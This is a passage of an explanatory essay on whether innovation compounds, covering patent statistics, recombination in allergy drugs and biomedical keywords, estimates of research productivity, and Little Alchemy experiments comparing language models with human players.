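Company policy can have a similar effect. IBM received more than 8,600 US patents in 2021 and just under 2,200 in 2025. *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights*, a report by the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, attributes the fall to IBM's decision to concentrate on a few areas. The fall equals about 2 percent of all US patents granted in 2025. Other companies now protect fast-moving technology as trade secrets, which keeps it out of the patent record.

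Patent law affects what people patent and how much a patent is worth to them. In 1982 Congress moved patent appeals to a single specialised court, and court rulings over the next two decades made it easier to patent software and business methods. These changes fall within the period in which Solé and colleagues found the highest exponent. Some of the growth in patents since 1982 may therefore come from inventors patenting things they would not have patented before.

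The patent office also must examine every application before granting a patent. The office had 8,255 examiners in 2015 and 8,599 in 2024, a rise of only 4 percent, according to USPTO's *Patent Stats* (2025). IFI CLAIMS puts the backlog at 540,000 applications in 2018. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by the US government's auditors, puts it at 838,000 in January 2025.

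The backlog makes the recent plateau weak evidence that invention has stalled, but it is too small to make the 2027 forecast plausible. If the office had granted a patent for each of those 838,000 applications, the total at the end of 2025 would have been about 13.3 million, about a quarter of the number on the curve. Applications fell by 9 percent in 2025, to 393,344.

Even patent classification codes can give a false impression of decline. IFI CLAIMS reports that H01L, the traditional code for semiconductors, fell more than any other major code among patents granted in 2025, during a boom in AI chips. A newer semiconductor code, H10D, entered the top 20 for the first time. Someone who followed only H01L would conclude that chip invention was shrinking, although part of the change was in how patents were classified.

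## Drug molecules and research papers

An examiner chooses a patent's technology codes, but a drug's parts are visible in its chemical structure. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, uses that structure to distinguish new parts from new combinations of parts. The parts are functional groups, small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves in the body. Acetaminophen, the active ingredient in Tylenol, has two functional groups attached to a ring of carbon atoms.

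### What goes into a new allergy drug

Teng used a standard chemistry algorithm to identify the chemical groups in 13,786 anti-allergic drugs that 310 firms patented between 1990 and 2010. Most of these drugs never reached the market. They contain 1,044 different groups. A drug counts as novel if it has a group that no earlier drug had. If all its groups are already known, it counts as a combination when the firm has never put them together before, and as a refinement when the firm has done so.

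Over the whole period, 79 percent of the drugs were combinations, 13 percent were novel and the rest were refinements. The novel share fell from 20 percent in 1990 to 8 percent in 2010, while combinations rose from 68 to 82 percent. The total stayed at about 650 new drugs a year.

These shares depend on the definitions. If a combination has to be new to the whole market, not just to the firm, the 79 percent share falls to 65 percent. The average number of groups per drug also rose from 4.3 to 5.4, which makes exact repeats less likely, as with patents. The novel share overstates how quickly new building blocks arrive. Thirteen percent of 13,786 is about 1,800 drugs, more than the number of groups in the data, so several drugs must often count as novel because of the same new group.

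### How much a larger stock helps a firm

Teng counted the groups each firm had used by the start of a five-year period and compared that number with what the firm patented during the period. An elasticity of 0.5 means a firm with 1 percent more groups patented 0.5 percent more. The last column adjusts for the number of drugs the firm had already patented, a rough measure of its size.

| What the firm produced | Elasticity | Output if the stock is twice as large | Elasticity adjusted for size |
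|---|---|---|---|
| All new drugs | 1.07 | 2.1 times | 0.88 |
| Novel drugs | 0.98 | 2.0 times | 0.77 |
| Combinations using other firms' groups | 0.55 | 1.5 times | 0.81 |
| Combinations of the firm's own groups | 1.87 | 3.7 times | 1.20 |
| Refinements | 1.29 | 2.4 times | 0.53 |
| Groups new to the firm | 0.33 | 1.3 times | 0.47 |

The last row comes closest to measuring the compounding exponent φ, because its stock and gain are both chemical groups. The first row compares drugs with groups, so its value of about 1 doesn't mean that a firm's stock grows exponentially.

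The elasticities also imply that patenting and adoption increase far more slowly with a firm's number of groups than the number of possible combinations does. The median firm had 23 groups, which can form about 34,000 sets of five. A firm with 77 groups can form about 20 million, nearly 600 times as many. The estimates imply that such a firm patented only about ten times as many combinations of its own groups as the median firm and adopted 1.5 times as many new groups.

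Even 0.33 may be too high for φ, because Teng has no data on each firm's research spending, and firms that know more groups probably also spend more. The adjusted figure of 0.47 is imprecise, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.1 to 0.8, and past patents are a poor proxy for a research budget. Still, the link between stock and output is more than an artefact of counting. When Teng replaced the groups in every new drug with randomly chosen ones, the adjusted elasticity for new drugs fell from 0.88 to 0.06.

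A firm with twice as many groups introduced about twice as many that no firm had used before, but the industry's yearly total of such introductions fell sharply even as its stock of known groups grew. Knowing more groups helps a firm reach the remaining ones before its rivals do, but each discovery leaves fewer for everyone. Unless research effort also fell, φ was negative for the industry's building blocks.

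### What Teng's model adds

To estimate how much recombination contributes to growth, Teng builds a model in which a firm pays for successes as follows:

spending = (A/2) · λ² / i^ζ

Here λ is the yearly rate of successes, i is the number of groups the firm holds, and A sets the general level of costs. ζ measures how much knowledge lowers the cost. Teng sets it at 0.55 for acquiring new groups and 1.45 for combining groups the firm already has. With these values the model roughly matches how unevenly firms hold groups and how much more valuable novel drugs are than combinations.

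If spending is fixed, λ rises as i^(ζ/2), so the exponent is about 0.28 for new groups and 0.73 for combinations. Teng's alternative calibrations give 0.13 to 0.28 for new groups and 0.55 to 0.85 for combinations. Only the exponent for new groups is a compounding exponent, because a combination in this model adds a product but no component.

In the model, however, firms that know more also spend more on research, because it pays better for them. This doubles the exponent for combinations to 1.45, so a firm with twice as many groups makes 2.7 times as many combinations, compared with 1.7 times on a fixed budget.

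In the full version, another firm may already know the group that a firm finds. The chance that a group is new to the market is (1+I)^(−6), where I is an index of all the groups discovered so far. This chance is 29 percent when I is at its starting value of 0.23, and it falls to 10 percent when I doubles. If firms keep finding groups at the same rate, φ for the industry's building blocks starts at about −1.1 and keeps falling.

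Growth in the model is proportional to the rate at which new products displace old ones. Without combinations of a firm's own groups, this rate falls by 30 percent. Without any recombination, it falls by about 80 percent immediately and eventually to zero.

The drug shares and the elasticities in the table are data, but these growth figures come from the model. The 80 percent largely restates the fact that about 80 percent of new products in the model start out as recombinations. The fall to zero occurs because the experiment allows only new groups, which the model's formula makes ever rarer. The model also assumes that recombination never runs out. The cost of a combination depends on how many groups a firm holds, not on how many combinations it has tried, so a firm with ten groups could keep combining them forever.

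Even with recombination, growth in the model settles at a constant rate. The model treats every new product as an equal improvement, so growth might slow if combinations are smaller advances than novel drugs. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, Teng finds that the stock market valued patents on novel drugs 183 percent more than patents on refinements. The premium was 95 percent for combinations using other firms' groups and 73 percent for combinations of a firm's own. Each drug may therefore be contributing less over time, even if the number stays steady at 650 a year.

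### Subject terms in biomedicine

*Evolution of biomedical innovation quantified via billions of distinct article-level MeSH keyword combinations* (Petersen, 2022) makes a similar count for about 25 million research articles. Specialists at the US National Library of Medicine label each article with terms from a controlled vocabulary, such as "Telomere Shortening", and mark the ones that describe its main topics. Petersen recorded when each of 27,875 terms first appeared, and when each combination of two, three or four terms first appeared.

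About 99 percent of new combinations contained only existing terms. This is weaker evidence about the importance of new terms than it seems, because a term counts as new only in the year it first appears. If researchers introduce a term in 1990 and connect it to 500 others over the next decade, nearly all of those pairs count as combinations of old terms. The same limitation applies to Teng's novel drugs.

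By 2018, researchers had used about 4 percent of the 388 million possible pairs of main-topic terms, but only six in a billion of the possible sets of four. The share of pairs in use had risen since 1975, so researchers were connecting terms faster than new terms were adding possible pairs. The share of sets of four in use had fallen.

Between 2005 and 2018, each article added an average of 0.7 new pairs of main-topic terms, or 1.4 if all terms count. These rates were steady, like the 0.6 new combinations per patent, but lower than before the early 2000s. They fell even though the average number of terms per article rose from about eight to ten. Eight terms form 28 pairs and ten form 45, so the chance that any given pair is new must have dropped. If the number of articles per year had been fixed, new pairs would have arrived at a constant or falling rate while the stock grew, which implies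 a φ of 0 or slightly less. Petersen also counts pairs that appear only once, so some of them may be of little use.

### Recombining ideas or replacing them

A new combination can also leave existing ideas in place. In *Innovation by Displacement*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) imagine a microwave oven with a built-in television, which would be novel but wouldn't replace either device. They argue that breakthroughs usually come from finding a better way to do what a dominant idea already does.

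They measure recombination by atypicality, which is high when a paper cites journals that rarely appear together in reference lists. Their measure of replacement is the disruption index:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If a is 60 and b and c are each 20, D is 0.4.

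Across 41 million papers, the more atypical ones were less disruptive on average, in every broad field, period and team size. Li and colleagues also compared two versions of each of 2,461 works, typically 2.5 years apart. When atypicality rose by 10 points between versions, the disruption score D fell by about 0.009. That is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but a D of 0.02 puts a paper in the top 5 percent.

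The share of papers with a positive disruption index (D) fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the share with positive atypicality rose from about a fifth to half. The yearly number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. If D identifies breakthroughs, they have not become more frequent, despite a much larger stock of ideas and many more papers.

Longer reference lists could explain part of the negative correlation. In one pair, the conference paper had 11 references and the journal version had 47. A longer list makes it more likely that later papers will also cite something on it, which lowers D even if the idea is the same. Li and colleagues tried another measure of recombination, the greatest distance between any two fields in the reference list, and got the same result. But adding references can increase that distance and never reduce it, so this check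 has the same problem. Their comparisons by field, period, team size and citations don't hold the number of references fixed. Petersen and two co-authors argued in 2023 that citation inflation biases the disruption index.

Atypicality also measures how far apart the combined ideas are, so it can miss combinations of nearby ideas. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers has a D of 0.71 but scores as conventional because all seven of its references are mainstream works of mathematics and logic. Turing could still have combined ideas from them. Some breakthroughs score highly on both measures, such as Watts and Strogatz's 1998 paper on "small-world" networks, which has a D of 0.53 and is in the top 1 percent for atypicality. So the evidence is mainly about combining distant ideas, and it describes an average tendency.

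The evidence that disruptive papers replace ideas on their own topic is uneven. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper on largely the same data, found that 52 percent of 49,077 highly disruptive papers shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4 percent for fields drawn at random. Ordinary papers would have been a better comparison, because papers usually cite work in their own field. Among papers with a positive D, topic similarity was 29 percentile points higher at the highest disruption than at the lowest in the later study, after adjustments, but only about 5 points higher in the earlier one.

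Unlike recombination, replacement leaves an agent with the same number of useful ideas, because the new idea makes an old one obsolete. Later gains may still come faster if the new idea lets the agent run each trial with less time or computing power. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, displaced an older design called the LSTM partly because it trains much faster on modern hardware. Researchers could then run more experiments with the same computing power.

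### Can recombination continue without new building blocks?

Combinations won't run out soon. The 1,044 chemical groups can form about 10 trillion sets of five, and firms patented fewer than 14,000 drugs in 21 years. Another 25 million biomedical articles, at the recent rate of 0.7 new pairs each, would raise the share of main-topic pairs in use from 4 percent to only about 8.5 percent. The flow of drugs held steady as new chemical groups became rarer, and patents kept increasing after new technology codes became rarer. In Teng's model, subsidies for recombination raise growth permanently, while subsidies for novelty raise it only temporarily. This result depends on the assumption that recombination never gets harder.

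New building blocks may matter because useful combinations may run out long before possible ones do. In Jones's model, for example, progress stops once researchers have found the best recipe that a fixed set of ingredients allows. The higher value of novel drugs also suggests that new groups do more than increase the number of possible combinations. However, Petersen found only a weak relationship between the number of new terms in a year and the number of new combinations that year. This could mean that new terms matter little or that they take years to spread.

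On this evidence, recombination can probably sustain a steady flow of new products for a long time, but neither the drugs nor the papers show the flow speeding up without more effort. In Teng's model, drugs never become components of other drugs, but an agent can build new programs from old ones, so it can gain components without new basic commands.

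## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists measure research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the research effort put into improving it. Counts of patents and drugs leave out that effort. If the fishing-out argument is right and researchers make the easy discoveries first, research productivity should fall as the technology advances.

Economists usually describe this with an idea production function:

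(dA/dt)/A = αS^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and the left side is its growth rate. S is research effort and α is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how strongly growth slows as the technology improves.

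Multiplying both sides by A gives dA/dt = αS^λ A^(1−β). With effort fixed, this is the compounding equation used throughout, with φ = 1 − β.

Falling research productivity therefore implies only that φ is below 1. If β is 0.5, φ is also 0.5, so a fixed team still adds more each year even as the growth rate falls. Each advance slows the next in absolute terms only if β is above 1, which makes φ negative.

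The best-known study of research productivity is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, questions the use of constant exponential growth as the benchmark for "harder". In the 2017 working-paper version, the source of the estimates below, Bloom, Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

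### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could hire, even if some of it paid for equipment. The measure also partly allows for falling talent, because less able researchers should earn less and so count for less.

Their best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady 35 percent a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. When a technology grows steadily and λ is 1, β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. For chips that is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, so φ is 0.8. In absolute terms, though, chip researchers became far more productive. Transistors per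 chip rose about three-million-fold, so each researcher added more than 100,000 times as many in 2014 as in 1971.

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. From 1969 to 2009, research on better seeds rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. The increases are smaller, between 1.7-fold and 7-fold, when research on crop protection, such as pesticides, is also counted.

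For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

The table converts these estimates to φ. For crops, the first figure counts only seed research and the second adds crop protection. The last column shows how much effort must rise, each time the technology doubles, to keep its growth rate the same.

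| Case | β | φ | Effort needed after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.15 times |
| US productivity | 3.4 | −2.4 | 11 times |
| Corn | 7.2 or 4.5 | −6.2 or −3.5 | 147 or 23 times |
| Soybeans | 6.3 or 3.8 | −5.3 or −2.8 | 79 or 14 times |
| Wheat | 6.8 or 3.7 | −5.8 or −2.7 | 111 or 13 times |
| Cotton | 2.5 or −0.9 | −1.5 or 1.9 | 5.7 or 0.5 times |
| Firms, by sales | 1.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 times |
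| Firms, by market value | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 times |
| Firms, by employment | 1.8 | −0.8 | 3.5 times |
| Firms, by sales per worker | 1.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 times |

Chip density is the only case with φ clearly between 0 and 1. The estimates for firms are mostly close to 0, and those for the economy and most crops are far below 0. Only cotton could have a φ above 1. Its yield growth nearly tripled between 1969 and 2009, so its φ is above 1 if cotton research rose 1.7-fold, but below 1 if it rose 11-fold.

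The company-level estimates come from publicly traded companies observed over three decades. Bloom and colleagues count only decades in which a company grew, which could bias the result, but research productivity fell almost as fast when they included the other decades and assumed 1 percent growth in them. A bigger problem is that a company's sales also depend on its rivals and customers, so they are a poor measure of its ideas.

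Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine, where they measure absolute gains rather than percentage growth. Research effort on new drugs rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Approved drugs per researcher fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, for a 5-fold drop over the whole period. If λ is 1, φ is therefore below 0 for the stock of approved drugs.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures cancer research effort by the number of publications. Each published clinical trial on breast cancer corresponded to about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but to less than one by 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so finding useful ideas may get easier before it gets harder. Survival also has a ceiling, so gains must eventually shrink however good the research is.

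### What the estimates assume

The size of φ depends on the scale used to measure A. If a chip's usefulness rises with the tenth root of its transistor count, usefulness grows by only 3.5 percent a year. The same research history then gives a β of about 2 and a φ of about −1. So the table doesn't show that chip research is fundamentally different from crop research. But as with counting pairs instead of skills, changing the scale in this way can't raise φ above 1.

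The estimates also assume that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, β for the US economy would be about 2 and φ about −1. φ would reach 0 if λ were about 0.16, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would raise the growth rate by only 12 percent. Bloom and colleagues argue that duplication should matter less when research expands gradually than when it doubles in a single year.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* that when research effort and technology both grow steadily, their growth rates determine only the ratio λ/β, not λ itself. For chips the ratio is about 5, which fits λ = 1 and β = 0.2 but also λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. In the extreme case, λ and β are both 0, so φ is 1 and the technology grows exponentially no matter how many researchers work on it.

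Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. The conclusion that φ is below 1 therefore rests partly on the common-sense belief that extra research helps. It is hard to believe, for example, that the semiconductor researchers of 1971 could have kept Moore's law going until 2014 without additional researchers.

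They also cite two meta-analyses by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira, which found that returns diminish weakly as the stock of ideas grows but fairly strongly as research effort increases. If that is right, duplicated work explains more of the fall in research productivity than the table suggests, and depleted opportunities explain less.

Another difficulty is deciding whose research to count. Intel's own research productivity fell 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so the growth in its research mostly reflects a young company becoming a large one. For the industry as a whole, productivity fell between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how research is counted. The corresponding values of φ are all close to 0.8, so this choice barely changes the estimate for chips.

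Research in other fields may also have improved chips. Bloom and colleagues point out that ignoring this help makes chip research look more productive than it was, which should hide a decline in productivity unless the help was greater in the early years. They know of no evidence that it was.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" covers only cases where research effort could be measured. The researchers considered the falling price of light but dropped it because they couldn't add up all the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The remaining cases are mostly long-running improvements to a single kind of product, where one would most expect new ideas to become harder to find.

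New products might then make up for slower progress on old ones, as electric power followed steam. Bloom and colleagues reply that research productivity has fallen for the economy as a whole, which includes new products. They acknowledge that inventing new products could still be as easy as ever if the number of researchers doing it stayed constant and all the additional researchers went into improving existing products. They consider this unlikely, because a growing population would normally put more people into both kinds of work.

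### More patents per dollar

Teresa Fort and four co-authors (2026) produced the 45-year panel of US firms that Marginal Revolution presented. They object that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth, such as regulation or weak competition, makes ideas look harder to find. They add that choosing a different β for each industry and period can always make the equation fit the data.

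Fort and colleagues study separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. Between 1977 and 2016, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about 50% overall but fell among publicly traded firms. Those firms account for a shrinking share of patents, so an apparent decline in research productivity in a study that covers only them may reflect a change in who patents.

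A given firm's patents have also become more responsive to its research spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research received about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, such a firm received nearly 5 percent more. Fort and colleagues caution that these estimates aren't causal.

They also test whether firms receive fewer patents over time than their research would predict. Only two of their 18 tests show a clear decline, but one of those is the most direct, comparing patents granted with research spending. That decline is hard to interpret because their model also lets patents become more responsive to spending. When the line relating patents to spending gets steeper, its starting point can fall even if firms get more patents at their usual levels of spending.

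The connection between a firm's patents and its growth has strengthened too. From 1977 to 1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose patent stock grew 10 points faster. From 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth that patents don't account for has fallen since the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas.

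If patents are the stock and λ is 1, these figures imply that φ is between 0 and 1. Patents per dollar of research rose by half over about 40 years, while the total number of US patents rose by about 70 percent between 1992 and 2014 alone. A lower λ would raise the estimate of φ, possibly above 1. But patent law changed during this period, so patents may have become cheaper to obtain without ideas becoming easier to find.

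Defenders of the original result could reply that Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement in productivity, whereas a patent can cover an improvement as small as the law allows. If each patent adds less than the one before, patents per researcher can rise while growth per researcher falls. Suppose productivity rises with the fifth root of the number of ideas. A β of 3.4 for productivity corresponds to 0.68 for ideas, so φ is −2.4 for productivity and 0.32 for ideas. Each researcher would find ideas at an increasing rate but contribute less and less to growth. The two studies could therefore both be right, though the fifth root is only an illustration.

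Fort and colleagues have evidence against this reply. Citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents both rose relative to research spending, although breakthrough patents surged in the middle of the period and then fell back. The stronger connection between patents and growth also suggests that patents haven't become trivial. But a firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals, so its patents may help it a great deal without raising total output. Fort and colleagues also accept that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find.

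### Ideas that don't spread

An essay in the magazine Asterisk builds on a 2025 draft of Fort and colleagues' paper to argue that markets are the problem. In its hypothetical example, researchers keep producing better seeds, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or consider them too risky. Crop yields stagnate even though research is going well.

The Asterisk essay cites work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average US firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute almost all of a related decline in competition to lagging firms catching up less with the leaders. The essay leaves open whether the underlying cause is market power, regulation or poor access to finance.

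Weak diffusion could explain part of the slowdown in the whole economy, and perhaps in farm yields, which are averages over real farms. It explains the slowdown in chips much less well. A new chip has the same number of transistors whether or not its maker gains market share, and keeping that number growing still took 18 times as many researchers.

Timing is also a problem for this explanation. US research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, and slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 of that. The rest comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort that did not speed up growth. If markets were the main cause, diffusion would need to have worsened for most of a century, by enough to cancel the effect of nearly all that extra research, but the essay's evidence covers only recent decades.

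Still, crop yields are an incomplete measure of agricultural ideas. A seed that needs less pesticide or labour can save farmers money without producing more bushels per acre. If research has shifted towards such goals, the large β values for crops are too high. Transistor counts have a similar weakness, since some chip research aims to reduce energy use, but the yearly growth in transistor counts stayed high.

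### Which causes would affect an AI agent

Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if lower gains per researcher are the main constraint, a large number of AI researchers is what the economy needs. It then asks what would happen if the constraint were something else. The answer depends on why research productivity fell. Some of the possible causes would not hold back an agent that reads quickly and can copy itself.

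One possible explanation for the fall in research productivity is the growing burden of knowledge. As Bloom and colleagues report, the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, their co-author) found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patent later in life and working in larger teams. Benjamin Jones argued that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. Later starts alone can't explain much of an 18-fold or 41-fold decline, because someone who starts research at 35 instead of 30 and retires at 65 loses only a seventh of their career. Narrower expertise and the effort of coordinating specialists could have a larger effect.

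An AI agent would avoid much of this burden. Its developer can train it on many fields once and then copy it, whereas each generation of people has to learn from the beginning. The agent would still be limited by how much it can consult at once. Because the burden grows with the stock of knowledge, removing it would lower β and raise φ. But φ would stay below 1 unless old ideas then helped research more than running out of easy finds hurt it.

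Duplicated work could be a larger or smaller problem for AI than for human researchers. A thousand identical copies may all try the same approach, whereas people with different training would try different ones. But copies can also keep a shared record of everything they have tried. Less duplication would make additional copies more useful, but for a fixed number of copies it would be a one-time gain that leaves φ unchanged.

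The average talent of researchers could fall as more people enter research, and Erdil and colleagues note that adjusting for wages may not fully correct for this. Copies of an AI agent don't have this problem because they are all equally able.

If new ideas aren't widely adopted, that needn't slow an agent's own learning, because a developer can give a skill that one copy has learned to all the others. It would still limit how much the rest of the economy gains. For example, farmers who don't buy better seeds developed by human researchers have no obvious reason to buy seeds developed by AI.

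A shortage of easy discoveries would affect an AI agent as much as anyone, even if the agent reads faster. Some tests also take time no matter who runs them. Trying out a new corn variety takes a growing season, and measuring five-year cancer survival takes five years.

More copies of the agent can compensate for ideas getting harder to find, but they count as more research effort. If λ is 1 and the number of copies grows by 10 percent a year, a technology with the β of chip density would eventually grow by 50 percent a year, and one with the β of the US economy would grow by about 3 percent. If the number of copies stayed fixed, percentage growth would keep slowing in both cases.

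## Experiments in games with a fixed table of recipes

In the online game Little Alchemy 2, researchers can count progress and effort exactly, whereas estimates of φ for crops or chips depend on rough measures of both. A player starts with four items (water, fire, earth and air) and combines two at a time. Water and fire make steam, for example, but most pairs make nothing. The player keeps each new item permanently and can use it in later combinations.

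The inventory is the stock, and each trial, an attempt to combine two items, is a unit of effort. The compounding exponent φ therefore depends only on how the number of discoveries per trial changes as the inventory grows.

Researchers also know the full recipe table, so they can tell how many discoveries a player missed. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, report that the game's 720 items form 259,560 possible pairs, of which 3,452 (about 1.3 percent) work.

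### What a growing inventory does

A player with n items can try n(n+1)/2 pairs, since an item can also combine with itself. With 4 items there are 10 pairs, and with 100 there are 5,050. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) reports that all 10 opening pairs work, so the first trial always succeeds. After that, the success rate of a random pair falls as the inventory grows.

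Many successes also produce nothing new. The game has 3,452 recipes for only 716 undiscovered items, or nearly five per item. Once a player has made an item, its other recipes only produce it again. The following table shows the effect, assuming recipes are spread evenly over all items.

| Items held | Pairs available | Pairs that work | Pairs that give a new item | Chance that a random pair gives a new item |
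|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,050 | 67 | 58 | 1.1% |
| 360 | 64,980 | 864 | 432 | 0.7% |
| 480 | 115,440 | 1,535 | 512 | 0.4% |
| 700 | 245,350 | 3,263 | 91 | 0.04% |

The number of useful pairs rises until the player has two-thirds of the items, but the chance of picking one at random falls throughout. For a player who chooses at random, φ is about −0.2 with 100 items and −1 with 360. The real game has more working pairs early on, because the first items appear in unusually many recipes. A player with 100 items must have had at least 96 working pairs, one for each item made, whereas the table has only 67.

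A trial yields at most one item, so a perfect player would make one discovery per trial, and φ would be 0. As in the urn models, this cap rules out acceleration over the whole game, because discoveries per trial start at 1 and can only stay there or fall. An imperfect player could still speed up for a while after a slow period. The game is therefore a good test of how well players avoid slowing down, but it could never produce the explosive growth of the pairwise model.

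### How people choose what to combine

Brändle and colleagues analysed three weeks of play from June 2019, covering 29,493 people and 4,691,033 trials. The average player tried 158 pairs and ended with 51 items, or about 0.3 discoveries per trial. Only 3,206 players got past 100 items, and nine found all 720.

Items differ greatly in how many other items they lead to. "Human" leads to 83, including "hacker" and "love", while "alien" leads only to "UFO". Brändle and colleagues call this property empowerment. They found that people were more likely to use a new item immediately if it was empowering, and more likely to keep playing after finding such an item. A model that included empowerment fitted people's choices better than one based only on trying rarely used items.

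Some of this may be a preference for pairs that look likely to work. When Brändle and colleagues compared each choice only with alternatives that had the same outcome, success or failure, empowerment still helped predict what people chose, but the effect was small.

They also simulated players over 200 trials. One that knew the recipe table and favoured empowering items did better than people. Random players and players that favoured rarely used items did worse.

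Players can't see the recipe table, so they have to guess from what they know about the world. To test how much that knowledge helps, Brändle and colleagues built two versions of an earlier Little Alchemy game with the same 345 items to discover. One kept the normal names and pictures, while the other used scrambled pictures and meaningless names such as "Vode" and "Nank". Participants earned 10 cents per item and could stop whenever they liked.

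With normal names, people tried 466 pairs on average and reached 89 items. With meaningless names, they tried 159 and reached 28, and their preference for empowering items disappeared. Subtracting the four starting items gives 0.18 discoveries per pair tried in the first group and 0.15 in the second. These rates are similar, but the first group sustained its rate until it had about three times as many items. Participants chose when to stop, so the second group's rate might have been much lower if its members had played as long as the first group did.

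So good judgement can offset much of the slowdown, as Agrawal and colleagues' model of prediction would suggest. But the players had that judgement before they started, because they already knew what people and clay were. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a larger inventory makes a player better at finding the next item.

### How language models compare with people

Pan and colleagues gave five language models 500 trials each and showed them their inventory and past attempts on each trial. The table gives the models' averages, along with Brändle and colleagues' figures for people. The last column leaves out the four starting items.

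| Player | Trials | Items at the end | Discoveries per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 500 | 177 | 0.35 |
| People | 158 | 51 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 500 | 85 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 35 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 500 | 25 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | 9 | 0.01 |

The two best models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pan and colleagues conclude that both beat people, who had found 42 items on average by trial 500. But 90 percent of those people had stopped before then, so the comparison favours the models. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 had 48 items at trial 200, slightly behind the human average of 51 after 158 trials. However, the human data leave out repeated attempts, while the models' 500 trials include them, which favours people. The result for o1 is stronger, since it kept finding items at a higher rate than people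 over a much longer game.

We can also estimate φ from DeepSeek-R1's figures. If we combine that one run with the model's average of 85 items at the end, DeepSeek-R1 made 0.22 discoveries per trial in the first 200 trials and 0.12 in the other 300, which gives a φ of about −0.6. This estimate is crude because it mixes a single run with an average, but Pan and colleagues also report that success declined in later trials as inventories grew. Nearly nine-tenths of the items were still undiscovered, so the model slowed down long before it ran out of items to find.

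Pan and colleagues argue that the weaker models "think too fast". Language models process input through a series of layers. In the larger Llama model, the signal for which item it would choose was strongest in layer 1, and the signal for how rarely it had used each item was strongest in layer 2. Information about empowerment was clearest in layer 72. The model may therefore choose an item before it has computed which items open up the most possibilities. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, alternated between reviewing past attempts and considering possible combinations before choosing.

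The experiments support only part of this explanation. When Pan and colleagues switched off the feature most closely linked to empowerment, the Llama model relied on empowerment even less, but strengthening that feature didn't improve the model's play. Giving GPT-4o explicit advice on strategy raised its average only to 43 items, which wasn't a statistically significant gain. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the cause is still unclear.

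Some models may also remember recipes from their training data, since Little Alchemy 2 is a popular game. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) replaced the item names with random letters in a version where the player has to make a particular target. GPT-3.5's success rate in the easiest tasks fell from 90 to 50 percent. The model may have lost its common-sense clues or been unable to recall the recipes, but the researchers didn't test which.

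Counting trials also doesn't account for the computing power each trial takes. DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more text per trial than GPT-4o, so its advantage would be smaller, and might vanish, if effort were measured in computing power. In a game with no penalty for extra trials, a model that uses less computing power per trial could make more of them.

### Groups that share discoveries

Sharing gives each player access to a larger stock without extra trials. Nisioti and colleagues tested this with groups of six copies of GPT-3.5, a model that did no better than random choice when it played alone. Groups whose copies worked in pairs and occasionally visited another pair found more items than groups in which every copy saw what all the others were doing.

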